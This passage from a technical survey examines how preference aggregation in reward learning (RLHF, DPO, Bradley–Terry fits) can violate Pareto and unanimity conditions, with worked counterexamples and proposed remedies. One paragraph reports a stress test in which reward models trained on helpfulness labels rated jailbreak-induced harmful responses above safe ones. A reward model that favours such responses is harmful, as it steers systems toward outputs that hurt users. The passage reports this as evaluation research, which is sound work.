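Leaving out the variance can favour options that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. A second group has the reverse preferences, and a third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but DPO ranks them first. The loss was modest when the researchers trained a language model, Llama-3-8B, on labels from three simulated groups. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases,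 and training on labels that all three groups agreed on raised agreement to 93.9%.

Weighted sums can also be derived without Harsanyi's axioms. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of anyone's rewards. Under mild conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way of combining the rewards that gives the same ranking whatever zero points we choose. Under the Nash rule, or a rule that maximises the reward of whoever is worst off, the ranking can change with the zero points.

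Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and that the number of labels is unlimited. A parameter β measures how consistently people choose the option with higher utility. It is about 4.6 for someone who would choose an option worth 0 to them over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

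If each person labels only one pair and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. To see why, suppose 19% of people value one special option at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair of options then splits the labels almost exactly evenly, and a slight adjustment of the numbers makes the split exact. No method can pick out the special option, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08.

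One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this bound. It searches for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in pairwise comparisons. RLHF can do worse. If training can change the model freely, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the bound, about 5.5. But developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and RLHF's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. If the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently, the worst-case distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses that people compare come from the original model.

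The calculation also averages Bradley–Terry utilities over a policy's random outputs, which treats them as vNM utilities. If half a slot is worth 0.6 on the Bradley–Terry scale to Ana and to Ben, a method with no distortion would still rank the split above the toss.

### What a label expresses

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat Bradley–Terry utilities as welfare and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding them up. This is reasonable when users rate answers to their own questions, but much harder to defend for two of the paper's datasets, on kidney allocation and trolley problems, where people judge what should happen to others. Someone who would allocate a kidney to the younger of two patients is expressing a moral view, and her own welfare hardly depends on the choice. The patients may disagree about such a case even if all the labelers agree.

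Labels can also reflect the instructions raters receive. For HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this dataset with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

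They reduced the last figure to 13% with a model that estimates a range of scores for each response and ranks responses by the low end of the range. They call this risk aversion, but the method lowers the rank of responses on which the two sets of labels conflict, and none of the raters had expressed any attitude to risk.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid the problem by interpreting the preferences as the developer's own, so they have only one principal. With several principals, an assistant can ask Ana which option she wants for herself or which option she thinks it should choose. Ben would give different answers to these two questions, because he would like Ana to have the slot given her deadline.

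### Measuring strength of preference

To measure how much each improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, each of which took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. They then asked labelers to choose between whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on the stated payments selected the model the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, stated payments selected the preferred model 92% of the time and plain comparisons 33%. This is good evidence that the stated payments contain information about trade-offs between prompts, even though they were hypothetical.

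The payments contain less information about risk. If Ana would pay $4 for half a slot and $10 for a whole one, the method gives the half a value of 0.4. It assumes that her utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that every dollar is worth the same to her. She should then be willing to pay $5 for a 50% chance of the whole slot. If she would pay only $3, the value of 0.4 doesn't correctly represent her preferences between gambles. The researchers could test this by asking directly what people would pay for such a chance, and they suggest lottery choices as a topic for future work.

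Another approach uses the time people take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a boundary on either side. A large difference in utility makes the balance drift faster, so the person answers sooner and more consistently. Without the response times, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

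With response times, researchers can estimate the average difference in utility even if each anonymous person answers only one question. For example, if labels are evenly divided between *a* and *b* but the people who choose *a* answer much faster, the average utility favours *a*. The method worked on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, where an estimate from the choices alone stayed biased. Standard datasets for language models don't include response times, although recording them would take very little effort.

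*ResponseRank* (2025) also treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that response times help most when rewards are large. When people choose the same option almost every time, their choices reveal little about how much better it is. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and using response times reduces this to polynomial growth.

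Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary. If Ben simply takes more care than Ana before answering, the method underestimates the strength of his preference and gives him too little influence. Even if Ana quickly chooses half a slot over nothing, she may still prefer the coin toss to half a slot.

### Learning from choices between lotteries

A more direct method is to ask people to choose between uncertain options. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, try this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Each of the robot's seven types of action can lead to a range of outcomes, which differ in features such as progress towards its goal, distance from pedestrians and number of collisions. Simulated users compare pairs of actions, and a learning algorithm estimates the weight they give each feature.

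Some of the simulated users maximise expected utility. Others follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people exaggerate small probabilities and give losses more weight than equal gains. In the milder of the two settings, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 1% chance counts as roughly 6 to 8%. A learner that assumes expected utility can fit such caution only by changing the rewards, for instance by assigning a collision a lower reward than the user does.

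The expected-utility learner kept choosing worse actions for these cautious users than a learner that estimated attitudes to risk separately. It did better than the other learner when users did maximise expected utility, because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people for future work.

Their result has a counterpart in the slot example. Suppose half a slot is worth 0.4 to Ana, on a scale where no slot is worth 0 and a whole one is worth 1. Suppose also that when she evaluates a gamble, she squares her chance of getting at least a given amount of computing time, as in rank-dependent utility. She is then indifferent between half a slot and a 63% chance of a whole one, because 0.63² is about 0.4. A learner that assumes expected utility infers from this that half a slot is worth 0.63 to her, rather than 0.4.

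The learner correctly predicts that Ana prefers half a slot to a coin toss for a whole one. But it wrongly predicts her choice between an 80% chance of a whole slot and a lottery that gives her a whole slot or half a slot with equal probability. It scores the 80% chance at 0.80 and the lottery at 0.82, while Ana scores them at 0.64 and 0.55 and so prefers the 80% chance. If nobody else is affected, a system that relies on this learner chooses the lottery and violates strict Pareto, even though it has learned from choices between gambles.

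### How to test the condition

A test of the ex ante Pareto condition should use outcomes that people care about for themselves, such as computing time or travel plans. Researchers should give every participant the same probabilities, so that agreement doesn't depend on different forecasts. They also need to know which answers came from the same person, but not that person's name.

Participants would compare both sure outcomes and lotteries. If Ana answers consistently, five questions about gambles, each halving the remaining range, would place her value for half a slot within about 0.03. Some questions should repeat the pattern of Allais's examples to check whether people satisfy independence. The researchers could then train one reward model on sure comparisons alone and another on the same number of labels, including some lottery choices. For pairs of lotteries absent from both training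 sets, they would count how often each model gives a lower expected reward to the lottery that everybody prefers.

Mistakes make unanimity hard to observe. If ten people all prefer the toss but each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, all ten choose the toss only 35% of the time. Asking each person five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 92%. Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent.

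The test also needs pairs of lotteries like the toss and the split, where people disagree about the sure outcomes but agree about the gamble. If instead one lottery gives everyone a better outcome whatever happens, any model that has learned each person's ranking of sure outcomes and gives everyone a positive weight will pass. If a model adds up separate utilities for each person with positive weights and still ranks the unanimous choice lower, the failure must come from an error in at least one person's utilities, not from the weights.

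## Reward models that rank a unanimously preferred option lower

A sure outcome is a lottery with one outcome, so the ex ante Pareto condition also applies to choices that involve no risk. If Ana and Ben both prefer one of an assistant's answers to another, a reward model that scores the second answer higher violates the condition. Ordinary reward learning can produce such a model even when the training data include everyone's true preference between every pair of responses.

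A reward model that can score each response independently cannot rank a unanimously preferred response lower. A Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by their Borda counts, and the unanimously preferred response has the higher count, because anyone who prefers the worse response to some third one also prefers the better response to that third one. But a real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it does this with one set of parameters for all responses, so changing one score also changes others.

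### Responses as points, people as directions

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest model of this kind, which they call linear social choice. Each response is represented by a point whose coordinates are its features. Each person's preferences are represented by a direction, and the person prefers whichever of two responses lies further along it.

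Suppose the assistant writes a daily report for Ana, Ben and Cleo. A report has two features, its amount of technical detail and its number of worked examples, both measured relative to a standard report at (0, 0). Ana and Cleo have identical preferences with direction (1, 1), so they like detail and examples equally. Ben's preferences have direction (−1, 0), so he dislikes detail and doesn't care about examples.

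The reward model is also a direction, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and its reward for a report *x* is

*r*(*x*) = θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂.

Whenever someone prefers *x* to *y*, training adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))), which is large if the model scores *y* much higher than *x*. Training then finds the θ that minimizes the total penalty, or loss. This is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

In a language model, the features would be the embedding, which is the set of numbers the network computes just before its last layer, and θ would be the last layer. Developers often train the embedding too, so Halpern and colleagues regard the linear model as a convenient special case.

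### The counterexample

Ge and colleagues start with three responses: *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). Ana and Cleo rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and Ben ranks them in reverse, so the group splits two to one on every pair.

For any one pair, a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69, best fits a two-to-one vote. The three gaps can't all be 0.69, because the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 0.47 between neighbours and 0.94 between *a* and *c*. Since *a* and *b* differ only by one unit of detail, θ₁ must be 0.47. Since *b* and *c* differ by one unit of each feature, θ₁ + θ₂ must also be 0.47, so θ₂ is zero. The model therefore gives no weight to examples, although two people like them and nobody dislikes them.

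The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each response. Each copy has slightly less detail than its original, and *c*′, the copy of *c*, also has slightly more examples. With shifts of 0.01 in detail and 0.02 in examples, the new fit is about (0.456, 0.023).

| Report | Position | Ana and Cleo | Ben | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
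| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All three people prefer *c*′ to *c*, but the model ranks *c* higher. Giving more weight to examples could correct this. However, increasing that weight enough to bring *c*′ level with *c* would reduce the average loss per person by about 0.002 on that pair and increase it by about 0.008 on the disputed pairs, so training doesn't make this change.

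In the published proof, *c*′ gains less in examples than it loses in detail, so a person with the direction (1, 1) would prefer *c*. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) notes that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the result. The position in the table is one way to correct it for the Bradley–Terry loss.

The theorem applies beyond Bradley–Terry, to every loss function that is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, provided that some value of the loss is below its value at zero. Changing the loss function therefore won't solve the problem unless the new one is outside this class.

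### Why training gives up the small difference

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a smaller example that has only one person. Suppose her direction is (0.5, 1), and she compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks the third above the second. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which gives the third response −0.09 and the second 0, so the model reverses her ranking of the two even though nobody disagrees with her.

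Hollender and Kraiczy compare θ's fixed length to a budget. Pointing θ towards the first feature creates a large gap on the two comparisons that involve the distant response. Pointing it towards the second would mainly help with one comparison between two nearby responses, where even the best θ can make only a small gap. Without the limit, the model could keep lengthening θ and would eventually get all three comparisons right.

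Disagreement between people also limits how large the rewards can grow, because widening the gap on a disputed pair in either direction increases somebody's loss. Training uses most of the budget on directions that many comparisons share, or in which responses lie far apart. In the counterexample, *a* and *c* are 100 times as far apart as *c* and *c*′.

In a related result about welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that reinforcement learning from pooled, anonymous labels does the most harm along directions that the training data misrepresent and that matter when people use the system.

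### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail not only with linear rewards but also when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their example again has three people. Two care only about the first feature, and one cares only about the second. All three therefore prefer a response at (δ, δ), for a small positive δ, to one at (0, 0).

The construction places the other responses so that the best possible scores for the disputed pairs are exactly those of the reward −*x* − *y*. It puts *d* + 1 responses on each of *d* lines, and no other polynomial of degree *d* or lower gives all of these responses the right scores. The fit therefore stays close to −*x* − *y*, which ranks (δ, δ) below (0, 0). The construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

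Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. For any fixed width of at least 2, unanimity can fail under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. Their construction uses 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks on a fixed embedding and of transformers of fixed architecture.

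In each theorem, the model is fixed before the set of responses on which it violates unanimity is chosen. If the set is fixed first, a sufficiently flexible model can give every response its own score and so respect unanimity on that set, but it may still violate unanimity on responses that nobody has compared.

Developers could also use a richer embedding. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices, into two parts. The embedding loss arises because different responses have the same embedding. The agreement cost arises because no single scale of rewards fits all the remaining comparisons.

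Suppose people choose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, each two thirds of the time. If the embedding can't distinguish *x* from *z*, the model must give them equal rewards and predict an even split between them. If the embedding can distinguish all three, the model would need a reward gap of 0.69 in each comparison to match these rates, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. With either embedding, the model's best prediction is an even split in every comparison. The richer embedding therefore turns embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total loss.

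Dong and colleagues show that, as an embedding becomes richer, a lower bound on the first part falls and one on the second rises. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often smallest at an intermediate size. They also prove that training the embedding and the reward together doesn't guarantee finding this size. However, an unrestricted scoring function can always ignore an extra feature, so adding one can't increase its lowest possible loss. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from limits on the scoring function, the data or the training.

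The tradeoff also doesn't justify choosing a coarse embedding to respect unanimity. Borda counts respect unanimous preferences even when majority preferences form a cycle, whereas an embedding that doesn't distinguish *c*′ from *c* forces them to be ranked equally.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. They assume that comparisons cover every direction equally and that the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison. If at least two people's reward vectors point in different directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses that don't appear in the data. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of others.

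The proof relies on symmetry. With such even coverage, the loss from one person's labels depends only on the length of θ and on how closely it points in her direction. Suppose θ ranks a pair against everyone's wishes. Then we can rotate θ, without changing its length, so that it points more closely in every person's direction. This lowers the loss from every person's labels, so the original θ wasn't the best fit.

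The assumptions are far from practice. Covering every direction takes infinitely many comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough for an approximate result. The result also assumes that every person labels all the comparisons without mistakes and has preferences that are exactly linear in a fixed embedding. Even with uniform directions, a Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a unanimous preference if responses are slightly further apart in some directions than in others. Random variation in distance does not cause this problem, provided it is unrelated to the direction and to the person.

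Distances are easier to correct than directions. Before computing the loss, a developer can divide the difference between each pair's features by its length, which doesn't change who prefers what. In the counterexample, this alone is enough to rank *c*′ above *c*, because the fitted weights become roughly (0.4, 1.1), giving examples more weight than detail. Correcting the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

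Even perfectly uniform data don't guarantee that the reward follows the majority on every pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51 per cent of people had one preference direction and 49 per cent another, following the majority would ignore the smaller group completely, whereas a weighted sum gives both groups some influence.

### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues keep the linear reward but do not fit it by minimising a loss. Their rule first computes each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses that a majority ranks below it. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring response among those that some linear reward could rank there while respecting all unanimous preferences.

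The explicit unanimity requirement is necessary. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote between two responses. In their example, one response beats eight others by majority but lies in the middle of them, where no linear reward can rank it first, so the rule must rank another response above it. Whichever response that is, the same majority results could have come from five people who all prefer the middle one to it.

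Under this rule, two groups that each rank *a* first can together rank *b* first, which never happens when utilities are summed with fixed weights. The rule also protects unanimous preferences only between sure outcomes. It outputs just a ranking of those outcomes, which doesn't determine whether a coin toss between *a* and *c* should rank above *b*.

Unanimity is also a poor guide to how well people fare overall. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) study how much total utility a voting rule can lose because it sees only rankings. When utilities are linear, they bound this loss by an amount that depends on the number of features, not the number of responses or voters.

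If no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, Ge and colleagues' rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues deal with this by letting each response's reward differ from the linear formula by its own correction. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as their way of breaking cycles allows. New responses have no correction, so they also propose a version that penalises the mistakes the linear formula makes on its own.

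The tests of the linear parts used data in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and an embedding with 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| With a penalty for linear mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% |

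The reversals therefore happen with real preferences, but they are uncommon. The figures measure agreement with the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't measure how often each method would reverse a unanimous preference about new statements. They also imply that around a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Complete agreement would be much rarer with hundreds of labelers, which is one reason Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying the condition to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of to people.

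Kim and colleagues change the rule differently, using pooled comparisons to work out what share of people could rank each response first and giving each response a probability that reflects its possible share. Their method never favours a response over one that everybody prefers to it. But this guarantee applies only to comparisons between single responses, so the method, like a random dictatorship, can still pass over a compromise that Ana and Ben both prefer to a random draw.

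### One model per principal

The remaining remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each principal and add their outputs with positive weights. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models for individual raters, observes that a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

The linear form did not itself cause the failure, because adding people's directions gives another linear reward that ranks *c*′ above *c*. With equal weights, the sum is (1, 1) + (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (1, 2), which gives *c*′ a value of 0.03 and *c* a value of 0. Any other positive weights would also put *c*′ first, because each person scores it higher than *c*.

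This method requires enough labels from each person, and a record of who gave each label. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed per person by learning a small set of basic reward functions from everyone's data and representing each person by a weight on each function. A voting rule then picks a winner from the personal models' rankings. To preserve unanimous preferences between lotteries, a developer would have to add up people's rewards instead of voting on rankings, using scales that reflect each person's attitude to risk.

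Such a sum satisfies the Pareto condition for the estimated utilities over every pair of lotteries, because its weights are positive. It may still violate the condition for the principals' true preferences if the estimates are inaccurate.

Suppose plan A starts both Ana's and Ben's jobs a few minutes earlier than plan B, and both of them slightly prefer it.

| | Plan A, true | Plan B, true | Plan A, estimated | Plan B, estimated |
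|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Ben | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

No estimate is wrong by more than 0.04, but the system chooses plan B. This choice is consistent with its estimates, which rank plan B higher for Ana and plan A higher for Ben. The system therefore treats their preferences as conflicting and uses the weights to decide between the plans.

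If every estimate is within *e* of the truth, the system can reverse a unanimous preference only when the weighted total gain is small, at most 2*e* times the sum of the weights. This agrees with the approximate version of Harsanyi's theorem, in which a ranking close to a weighted sum violates the Pareto condition only slightly. More labels from each person should also reduce the errors, whereas the pooled model in the counterexample failed even with complete data.

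Having more principals also helps if the errors in their estimated gains are independent. Suppose everyone gains 0.02 from plan A, and each error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system then picks plan B 29 per cent of the time with two people, 10 per cent with ten, and 0.2 per cent with fifty.

Shared errors don't cancel in this way. If the models underestimate everyone's gain by 0.03, the system picks plan B however many people it serves. Personal models built from the same basic reward functions are likely to share some errors, because a feature missing from those functions is missing from every model. Limiting the size of the parameters can also produce shared errors. If Ana and Ben both had the direction (0.5, 1) from Hollender and Kraiczy's example, and the developer fixed the length of each model at 1, both models would make the same mistake, and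 so would their sum.
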